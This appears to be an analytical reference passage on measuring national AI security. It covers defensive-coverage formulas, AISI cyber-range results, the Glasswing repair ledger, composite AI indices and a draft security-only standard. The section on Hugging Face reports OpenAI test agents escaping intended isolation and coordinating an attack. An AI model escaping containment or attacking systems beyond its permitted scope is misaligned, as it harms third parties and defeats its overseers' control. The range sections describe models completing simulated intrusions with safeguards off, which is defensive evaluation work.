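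Dependence on a foreign supplier adds a risk of coercion. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released a version of Mythos with built-in safeguards. Days later, according to BCG, the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. A foreign clinic that used it to draft letters could have gone back to typing them, but one that relied on it to watch for intruders would have had no monitoring until it found a replacement.

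## Exercises, trials and incidents as evidence of defence

A country can have plenty of chips, strong models and millions of AI users and still leave its hospitals open to attack. Defensive coverage is the share of what a country must protect that it has secured against AI-enabled attack. It is the measure closest to the purpose of a security-only standard, but it has the least data behind it. Governments publish counts of attacks and researchers publish results from simulated networks, but neither shows how much of a country would keep working during an attack.

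### What coverage would measure

To calculate coverage, an official lists everything the country must protect, gives each entry a weight for its importance, and estimates the share of each entry that would withstand an attack. If entry i has weight wᵢ and protected share pᵢ, then

coverage = sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ) / sum of wᵢ.

In the invented example below, a health ministry and a finance ministry agree on every protected share but disagree about importance.

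| Service | Protected share (%) | Health ministry's weight | Finance ministry's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Hospitals | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Water | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Banks | 90 | 15 | 30 |
| Government networks | 80 | 10 | 25 |
| Coverage | | 59.5 | 70 |

The finance ministry reports ten more points of coverage without having repaired anything. Neither ministry has made an error, because the weights express how much harm each would accept to different services. The sum also treats the services as separate, but hospitals and water pumps need electricity, so a successful attack on the grid would remove some of the protection shown for them in the table.

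Choosing what goes on the list is as much of a problem as choosing the weights. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, an article on the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a security company executive says that energy, water, transport and healthcare are especially consequential targets, but that supply chains, manufacturers and retailers are at risk too. A consultant adds that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors. If the health ministry added small suppliers to its list with a weight of 20, and only a fifth of them could withstand an attack, its coverage would fall from 59.5 to 53 per cent. A government could therefore raise its score by leaving such organisations off the list.

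Defenders have to prioritise some systems over others. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* quotes Alex Hornberger of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the American military's computer infrastructure: "I can't protect everything at this point, right?" He wants agencies to identify the systems their missions depend on and defend those first. He also wants them to focus more on limiting the damage from successful attacks and less on patching, or installing software fixes.

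His second point affects what counts as protected. A hospital with a known flaw in its booking system fails if the test is whether intruders can get in, but it may pass if the test is whether patients still receive treatment while staff rebuild the system. The second test better fits a security-only standard, which concerns harm to people. Under either test, an official has to specify the attacker, because a network that would withstand attacks using last year's models may not withstand attacks using this year's.

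Counts of real attacks can't replace this estimate. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures omit attacks that nobody noticed and don't show how many organisations withstood an attempt. Serious incidents could also increase while defences improve, if the number of attackers grew faster.

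### Simulated attacks on company networks

The most careful public evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where people or AI models can practise attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a result from a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

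In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI gave it access to the network, told it to attack and let it process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

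Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. AISI warned against treating this as evidence that industrial equipment was safe, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished both ranges.

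By December AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review its design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and has stronger login controls and software that watches individual computers for malicious activity. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no planted route, and that two OpenAI models found their own.

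| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

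Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The ranges lacked several defences that a well-run organisation would have. The Last Ones had no people defending it and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. Its network was small, without real users or the cloud services on which most companies rely. AISI had also turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and a set-up error let the models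 start further inside the network than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, whereas a member of the public using the same models would have faced refusals and monitoring.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. His remarks suggest how an official could use a range to estimate coverage. An organisation with weaker controls than Zero Energy and nobody watching its network should count as unprotected against an attacker who has such a model without safeguards. Whether an organisation with a good security team is protected remains an open question, because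 AISI has not yet published a test that includes one.

Security teams have more time to respond to an attack on a hardened network. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to shut down an important system can still take an hour. The same article warns that some AI-run intrusions go from first entry to data theft in minutes, too fast for humans alone to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours to defeat Zero Energy. A team that noticed the attack in the first few hours could have spent an hour deciding and still stopped it, but nobody has measured whether a team would have noticed it.

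### A laboratory trial with novices

There has been one large experiment in biology that tested people instead of models. In a randomised trial published in 2026, researchers divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use the internet without AI. The main outcome was completion of the core series of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the other group achieved.

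These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made people worse at the task. It also cannot rule out a sizeable benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, which would nearly double it. With so few people finishing in either group, only a very large effect would show up clearly.

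The trial is good evidence that written advice from the models of that time did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about newer models, and no similar trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Unlike a repaired network, the difficulty of laboratory work protected people in 2025 without any government having to provide it, and a government cannot count on that difficulty to last.

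### Detection at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, which investigated at the time of OpenAI's own report in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Identifying the likely source took nine days from the first intrusion, even though OpenAI ran the agents and could examine their records. A government under attack from a foreign model would not have those records. It would have to protect its services, and perhaps decide whether to retaliate, before it knew who was responsible.

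The incident also affects the list of what a country must protect. A list of power stations, hospitals and banks would omit both the company that the agents attacked and the test system they escaped from. If isolation can fail at a leading AI company, its test systems belong on the list as a possible source of harm. One incident can't show how often this happens, and an attack by agents in a test may differ from one planned by a hostile state.

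Deliberate attacks have also become common. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. CISA did not give a total or say how many of the targets had withstood the attacks, according to Help Net Security's account.

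### Early access for defenders

Companies can improve coverage by giving defenders a strong model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which it began on 7 April 2026. It gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that make or run important software, instead of selling the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, when the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

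The partners do not have to reveal how many of these flaws they have repaired. Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's separate work on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic scans this software, reports flaws to its maintainers and publishes a ledger of the findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger's November edition, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

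*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 as the project's result. That goes too far, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compared the criticism with Anthropic's own data. Only the open-source part of the project is visible from outside, so the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The ledger may also be out of date. In September VulnCheck could find only 202 findings marked as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421. Even 421 was less than 2 per cent of the 26,153 findings then listed.

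The security expert Bruce Schneier noticed the same gap earlier, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there is "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details is a big problem. Some delay is normal, though. According to Anthropic, researchers conventionally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they disclose it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users can update first.

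Most of the gap is more likely due to a shortage of people to check and repair the code. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Most of them work for little or no pay. Even mistaken reports take time to check, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A model that can produce thousands of reports a month does little to improve coverage if only three volunteers are available to read them.

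Other programmes put more effort into repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a scheme to which the software company Red Hat and its parent, IBM, have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. The engineers confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair for the exact version a customer uses and test the corrected software. They have repaired more than 400 new flaws since June, but customers must still install the repairs, so even this figure overstates the gain in coverage.

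An organisation can fix a flaw faster when the people who find it also control the system. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including an error in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

### How faster repair can replace a longer lead

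The value of early access depends on how long defenders have before attackers get similar models, and on how much they repair in that time. A simple illustration shows how the two combine. Suppose that defenders start with a set of weaknesses that a new model can find, and that they fix half of the remaining weaknesses every T months. If attackers get a similar model after L months, the share that defenders have fixed by then is

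coverage = 1 − 2^(−L/T).

If the repair time T is three months, a lead of eight months gives 84 per cent coverage and a lead of four months gives 60 per cent. Defenders with the four-month lead can also reach 84 per cent if they halve T to a month and a half.

| Time to fix half of what remains | Coverage after a four-month lead (%) | Coverage after an eight-month lead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 84 | 98 |
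| 3 months | 60 | 84 |
| 6 months | 37 | 60 |
| 12 months | 21 | 37 |

Only the ratio of the lead, L, to the repair time, T, matters, so halving T has the same effect as doubling L. A defensive standard still has a relative part, because L depends on how quickly a rival or a criminal group catches up. But a government can also improve its security by shortening T. It can hire people to repair software, pay maintainers and require hospitals to install updates, none of which threatens another country. Lengthening the lead usually means slowing the rival down or racing further ahead, which is how the security dilemma begins.

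By the same formula, a country needs a lead of about 4.3 times its repair time to reach 95 per cent coverage, or 13 months if the repair time is three months. AISI measured a much shorter lag, four to seven months, for open-weight models in hacking. To reach 95 per cent coverage with a four-month lead, the country would have to fix half of its remaining weaknesses about every four weeks.

Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. If an organisation fixed half of its remaining weaknesses every day, a lead of one week would give it 99 per cent coverage, and a longer national lead would hardly help it.

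The available records suggest that repair is much slower than in any row of the table, at least for open-source software. If maintainers had fixed half of the remaining findings every three months, they would have repaired about 9,600 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger between September and November, but the ledger shows only 15 repairs. Gaps in the ledger could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

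A delay before repairs begin also uses up part of the lead. If maintainers need two months to check a report before they start work, a four-month lead gives 37 per cent coverage instead of 60, and an eight-month lead gives 75 per cent instead of 84. Paying people to check reports may therefore do more good than buying a model that finds more flaws.

The illustration also favours defenders by assuming that attackers can use only the weaknesses defenders have already found and that every weakness can be repaired. It ignores later models, which may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Fixing 84 per cent of flaws could also leave far fewer than 84 per cent of hospitals free of them. If a hospital has ten weaknesses, each with an independent 84 per cent chance of having been fixed, the chance that all ten have been fixed is less than one in five. This is a good reason to measure coverage by counting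 the services that would keep running, including those that can isolate an infected computer and carry on.

The length of the defenders' lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics consider GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 went on sale within weeks of the start of Glasswing, so if the sceptics are right, defenders had little time alone with a model of that strength. But OpenAI controls who uses GPT-5.5 and can refuse dangerous requests, so its release probably shortened that lead without ending it.

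### Do the same models help attackers more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so the balance depends on who gains more from them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers usually gain more in biology and critical infrastructure. Operators often leave infrastructure software unpatched for years, sometimes decades, because they may be unable to interrupt a service, the developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. An attacker needs only one weakness that the operator has missed. In biology, developing a treatment takes much longer than releasing a pathogen, which then spreads by itself.

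AI also puts smaller organisations at greater risk because it lets attackers examine more targets closely. According to Roth, skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automatic scans. AI agents can examine a small company's forgotten websites and old software as thoroughly as a bank's. A country may have to add organisations to its list for the first time if they had relied on being too obscure to attack.

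The usual reply is that defenders know their own systems and can act first if a company gives them early access to its AI models. Defenders can also change the system under attack, which an attacker cannot prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, saying that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. The balance therefore depends on how quickly a system can be repaired. Strong models may favour defence where one company can send a patch to every user within days, but they are likely to favour attack at a power station that shuts down for maintenance once a year.

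Defenders can also remove software they do not need, which spares them from having to find each flaw in it before attackers do. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 large open-source projects. Anthropic argued that closing off such code reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in it at once, including flaws that attackers are already using. After Anthropic reported its results, the developers of OpenSSH, a tool that administrators use to control computers remotely, put about 20 per cent of its code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. Roth recommends the same approach for whole organisations and says some should withdraw services entirely.

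This reply is fairly strong for hospitals and offices, but weaker for weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If a military needs five years to fix half of its weaknesses, the formula gives 9 per cent coverage after an eight-month lead. Generous and colleagues doubt that a country could repair such systems fast enough if AI sped up the discovery of ways to defeat them. They think it safer to keep several different means of retaliation ready, although they admit that this could start an arms race.

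For biology, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to any model that can help engineer weapons of mass destruction. This protects people only while every such model has an owner who enforces the restriction. A government could also prepare to respond faster to an outbreak by keeping laboratories and vaccine factories ready, but it would have to pay for them for years without knowing which disease they would be needed for.

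## Composite indices that add the measures into one score

A composite index is one score made by weighting and adding several indicators. The choice of weights affects the score even within a single measure, since a health ministry and a finance ministry that weight the same services differently will report different levels of defensive coverage. The problem grows when a government combines coverage with chips, models and everyday use. Several organisations publish composite indices of national AI strength. These are meant to measure activity, readiness or market position, but ministers use the results more widely. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) warns that governments "invest for the index", for example by publishing a glossy strategy because it earns points.

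### How publishers build an index

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, describes the best-documented example, an index of 42 indicators for 36 countries, grouped into eight pillars. The indicators include private investment, patents and notable models, as well as social media posts about AI and mentions of it in parliament. The team wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but too few countries survey it. None of the indicators measures whether a country's hospitals or power grid would withstand an attack.

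Dollars and patents cannot be added together, so the team converts every indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

scaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The leading country always gets 100, so every score is relative. In 2023 private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had no private investment, China would get 11.5 points. If American investment then doubled, China would drop to 5.8 points even though its own investment had not changed.

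Next come the weights. Four senior members of the Stanford team each gave every indicator and pillar a weight between 0 and 10, and the index uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data were patchy. Where a country's figure is missing, the team fills in the median of the other countries. Finally, with w for an indicator's weight, x for its scaled value, W for a pillar's weight and p for its score,

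p = sum of (w × x) / sum of w, and index = sum of (W × p) / sum of W.

Some publishers average everything equally instead of choosing weights, but individual indicators can still end up with unequal weights. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine AI indices, including the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. For the 2024 edition, Oxford Insights averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into a total score. A national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, so it made up a twelfth of the total. Cybersecurity shared its dimension with four other indicators and made up a sixtieth. A government could therefore gain five times as much by publishing a strategy as by raising its cybersecurity score from zero to full marks.

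The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculates its AI Preparedness Index as a simple average of four dimensions. According to Puerta Pereira, the underlying indicators include fixed telephone lines and postal reliability. These may be sensible signs of readiness for online commerce, but they have little to do with protection from AI.

### The current rankings

The Global AI Index was started by Tortoise Media, a British news company that now publishes it under the name of the Observer, the newspaper it bought in 2025. The index covers 93 countries, according to Taiwan News. The intellectual property blog IP Wave gives the weights from an earlier edition: research 26 per cent, commercial ventures 24, talent 15, development 14, infrastructure 11, operating environment 6 and government strategy 4.

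*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and converts market shares in each into a score from 0 to 4. It compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+, made up of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and six others, including South Korea and Taiwan.

| Index | Indicators | Weights | Result |
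|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 edition | 23 | Staff judgement (2024 method) | United States 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59 |
| Observer, formerly Tortoise | 108 | Unequal | United States, China, Singapore |
| Rhodium Group | Market shares in eight layers | Simple averages | G7+ dominant in semiconductors and cloud, China in raw materials |
| BCG | 19 | Simple averages | United States ahead of China |

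The United States comes first in every index in the table that ranks single countries, but lower places are much less stable. In the 2024 edition of Stanford's index, Britain was third and India fourth for the year 2023. A year later, Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* (2025) reported that India had risen from seventh in 2023 to third in 2024, and Britain from sixth to fifth. Stanford had therefore ranked 2023 twice, placing both countries three places lower the second time. The likely cause is a change of method, since AI Spectrum India reports that the new edition cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23. Fattorini and colleagues had already warned that slight changes in weights can move mid-table countries a long way, and only about nine points separated third place from tenth.

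The rankings are also old by the standards of AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data only to 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said the next update would come by the end of 2026. By comparison, the best American and Chinese models are only months apart.

A publisher can also change the ranking by adjusting for country size. Dividing Stanford's 2023 scores by population puts Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third. Tortoise combined total capacity with capacity relative to population and economy (Security Informed, 2024). Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the telecoms trade press, argues that AI matters when it runs factories, ports and hospitals. It ranks China first and South Korea second, and the United States is not in the top eight.

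Levy Yeyati measured how far such indices agree. Across five of them the average correlation was 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and adding two indices of AI governance lowered it to 0.33. The Stanford and Tortoise indices had a correlation of 0.88. China's best and worst ranks across the seven indices were 31 places apart, and India's were 61 apart. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a country can be good at research and poor at regulation. But even on innovation and research, where the indices were meant to measure the same thing, the average correlation was only 0.58.

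The choice of a single indicator can affect a score as much as the weights do. BCG scales each value against the highest country's, and it uses the power capacity of all data centres as a proxy for AI computing. China had 31 gigawatts against more than 50 in the United States, so it scores about 0.6. BCG also cites an eightfold American lead in AI computing power, which would give China a score of only 0.125. Rhodium adjusts for a similar problem in its energy estimate. It expects China to have enough spare electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, but Huawei's equipment needs about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, so the adjusted figure is roughly 110 gigawatts.

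### National power in zettaFLOPS

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose a shorter list of measures. The first is a country's total AI computing power in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is 10^21 operations a second, or about a million H100s working on 16-bit numbers. The other three are counts of frontier models: those of the newest generation, those of the last three generations, and all of them. They score sovereignty separately, from 0 to 1, as the share of the computing power and of the models that the country controls itself.

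They reason by analogy with air forces, where a few modern fighters can beat a larger fleet of old ones, and a country that buys its aircraft abroad depends on the seller. They call the measures notional and leave the calculation to later work.

China's sovereign share depends on how "sovereign" is defined. ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's compute is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.8 zettaFLOPS. If "sovereign" means chips made by Chinese companies, the share is 0.32. If it means every chip inside China, including smuggled ones, the share is 0.64. Under the second definition, the share would rise to 1 if foreign companies cancelled all of China's rentals, even though its total compute would fall by more than a third. A government that tracked only the share would mistake this loss for progress. Clancy and Naugle do report the total alongside the share, so a reader can notice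 the drop.

### Two reasonable sets of weights

In an invented example of the weighting problem, officials score three countries from 0 to 100 on compute, best models, deployment and defensive coverage. One official thinks chips and models matter most because a country can use them for any purpose, and weights the four measures 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Another thinks people are safe only if defences are in place, and weights them 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent.

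| Country | Compute | Models | Deployment | Coverage | First official's score | Second official's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 50 | 30 | 74.5 | 53 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 62 | 60.5 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 80 | 80 | 49.5 | 68 |

The first official ranks the countries A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. Better data would not resolve the disagreement, since they already agree on every figure. If compute and models have equal weights, and the other two measures also have equal weights, A ranks above C as long as compute and models together get more than 44 per cent of the total. Officials have no good reason to choose 50 per cent over 40, though that choice determines whether A or C ranks higher.

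Without weights, officials can still say that one country is ahead of another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This gives a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. None of the three countries above is ahead of another by this test. A fourth country with scores of 25, 40, 60 and 50 would be behind both B and C whatever the weights, but it could not be ranked against A, which scores lower on deployment.

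Each added measure makes such clear cases rarer. If a separate coin toss decided the leader on each measure, one of two countries would be ahead on all four measures one time in eight, and on all of Stanford's 42 indicators about one time in two trillion. Real indicators tend to rise together, so clear cases are much more common than that. But the United States and China are not a clear case, since the United States leads in AI chips and China leads in raw materials.

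Some researchers accept the partial order and do not build an index. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists compute, economic conditions and talent for eight jurisdictions but does not combine them into a score, partly because its sources define the same terms differently.

### Spare chips and undefended hospitals

Adding also allows compensation, meaning that a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. With the first official's weights, country A would keep its total of 74.5 if its defensive coverage fell from 30 to zero, leaving no hospital protected, and its compute rose from 90 to 97.5.

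Investors can accept an index that lets strengths make up for weaknesses, because a gain in one holding does offset a loss in another. A fund that likes A's chipmakers can also buy their shares and ignore its hospitals. In security, however, the attacker chooses the target and will look for the weak point, so the average of the strong and weak points is a poor measure of the harm. Strength elsewhere also does not help the people harmed, because a patient whose hospital has lost its records gets no help from a training cluster 500 kilometres away.

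A shortage of one input can also hold back a country that is strong in others. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which goes into the cores of fibre-optic cables, and Rhodium points out that a shortage could stall data-centre construction in countries that dominate chip design. Clancy and Naugle expect a country with plenty of chips to stop growing when it runs short of electricity or cooling water.

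Publishers can multiply scores instead of adding them, which limits how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. BCG does this once, when it multiplies the number of mobile subscriptions by their affordability. For the invented countries, the fourth root of the product of the four scores is 58 for A, 61 for B and 54 for C, whereas a simple average would put A first. A country with no defensive coverage would score zero. But multiplying still lets more compute make up for some exposure, and publishers have to choose weights either way.

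Separate minimums prevent a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another. If officials require at least 30 each on compute, models and deployment and at least 50 on coverage, B and C pass and A fails, however many chips it adds. Officials must still choose each minimum, and a country that scores 49 is hardly worse off than one that scores 50. They can, however, debate each minimum separately, with a particular attack in mind, without deciding how many chips a hospital is worth. Minimums also do not rank countries, but a sufficiency standard does not need a ranking.

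The strongest reply is that a government can use spare chips to protect essential networks by monitoring them. But the country benefits only after it has connected the systems and repaired the flaws, and a minimum on coverage would count the improvement at that point. The minimum would have to apply to each service separately, because defensive coverage is a weighted sum, so strong protection for banks can offset weak protection for hospitals.

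### How well older power indices predicted winners

Political scientists were building indices of national power long before AI, and they can test them against two centuries of wars and disputes. The best-known is the Composite Index of National Capability from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts since 1816. The index is an equal-weight average of a country's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population.

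The index sometimes gives odd results. It put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States from the early 1970s, although the Soviet economy was much smaller, and put China ahead of the United States in the mid-1990s. In 2007 China scored about 0.20 and the United States about 0.14.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that this pattern arises because the index counts gross resources without subtracting what a country must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A large, poor population therefore raises a country's score, even though that population uses much of what it produces just to survive. As a rough net measure, Beckley proposed multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. By Angus Maddison's historical estimates, China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but Britain's output per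 person was about six times China's. Beckley's measure makes Britain about three times as powerful, which is more consistent with its victories in the Opium Wars.

Beckley found that his measure predicted the winners of great-power wars and disputes over 200 years more accurately than the gross measures. He also substituted it into recent studies by other scholars, and it fitted the data better in most of them. It is still a crude guide, since both kinds of measure wrongly predict that the United States would win in Vietnam.

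In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel put the Correlates of War data to a harder test. They found that the usual ratio of two countries' scores predicted how disputes ended barely better than guessing. They then used machine learning on past disputes to combine the same six components into a new score. It predicted about ten times better, so much of the fault lay in the fixed formula.

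Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because the record of AI-enabled attacks between states is short and largely secret, whereas Carroll and Kenkel had a long list of disputes with known results. Even a good record of winners would not be quite the right test, because a country can win a dispute after its water supply has failed for a month.

Beckley's subtraction is easier to apply to AI. Suppose one country has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 of them for services it cannot interrupt, while another has 50 units and uses 10 of them for such services. The first country has twice as much computing power in total, but in an emergency it could move only 20 units to defence, while the second could move 40.

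## A security-only standard drafted and applied to three countries

A country can have a high total score while one of its hospitals is undefended, so a security standard works better as a short list of things that must not happen. Richard Nixon adopted a list of that kind for nuclear forces in 1969, in National Security Decision Memorandum 16. The National Security Council recorded that agencies were to use it "pending further studies". The AI standard below is also provisional. It was drafted as an illustration for this reference, no government has adopted it, and its numbers are mainly meant to illustrate what officials would have to decide.

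### The draft

A country would have enough AI capability if all five of these statements were true:

1. No rival's AI could disable the country's means of retaliation or its essential services.
2. No rival would gain by striking first in a crisis.
3. A foreign supplier that cut off its models or chips would not leave the country's defences without capable AI.
4. Small groups could do only limited harm with AI.
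5. The country's preparations would not look to others like an attempt at dominance.

Two rivals can meet every requirement on the list at the same time, as long as defending costs no more than attacking. The draft leaves out Nixon's rule about comparative losses, which was too vague to test. The draft's rule about suppliers has no counterpart in 1969, when the United States built its own warheads and missiles.

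The next table lists a measure for each aim and who would check it. It treats the ability to retaliate and essential services as separate aims because a country could keep one and lose the other.

| Aim | Indicator | Provisional threshold | Who checks | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation survives | Means of striking back that no single breakthrough would defeat | At least two | Cleared experts who report to legislators | Yearly |
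| Essential services keep running | Results of exercises in which testers attack with the strongest model available | All 29 organisations sampled in each service keep working or recover within a day | National cyber agency, with outside observers | Twice a year |
| No gain from striking first | Share of usable compute at the largest single site | A tenth or less | Defence ministry and an outside panel | Yearly |
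| Defences outlast a cut-off | Chips and model files under the country's control | Enough for 90 days, with a model at most 12 months behind the best at hacking tasks | National auditor | Every three months |
| Small groups do limited harm | Exercises with the best downloadable model and $10,000 per target, and laboratory trials with novices | All 29 organisations hold out, and AI does not double novices' success | AI testing institute and health agency | Twice a year, trials yearly |
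| Posture does not threaten | Published aims and undeclared frontier projects | No aim of lasting superiority and no hidden project | Rivals | With each new strategy |

Most of these numbers are judgements, but a few follow from arithmetic. If a tenth of a country's hospitals would fail under attack, 29 hospitals chosen at random would all pass only about 5 per cent of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If all 29 pass, that is therefore good evidence that at least 90 per cent of the country's hospitals would hold. If one failed, officials would need a sample of about 46 with no other failures to reach the same confidence. Each service has its own minimum, so strong banks cannot make up for weak hospitals. Testing five services would take 145 exercises a round. Testers could attack copies of real networks to avoid endangering patients.

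Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, defeated AISI's hardened range. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper, with a median cost of $168 per attempt, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. The only large laboratory trial with novices had 153 participants, but researchers would need about 350 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6 to 12 per cent.

### The three countries

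| Aim | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation survives | Met | Unknown | Unmet |
| Essential services keep running | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No gain from striking first | Met | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defences outlast a cut-off | Met | Met | Unmet |
| Small groups do limited harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Posture does not threaten | Unmet | Unknown | Met |

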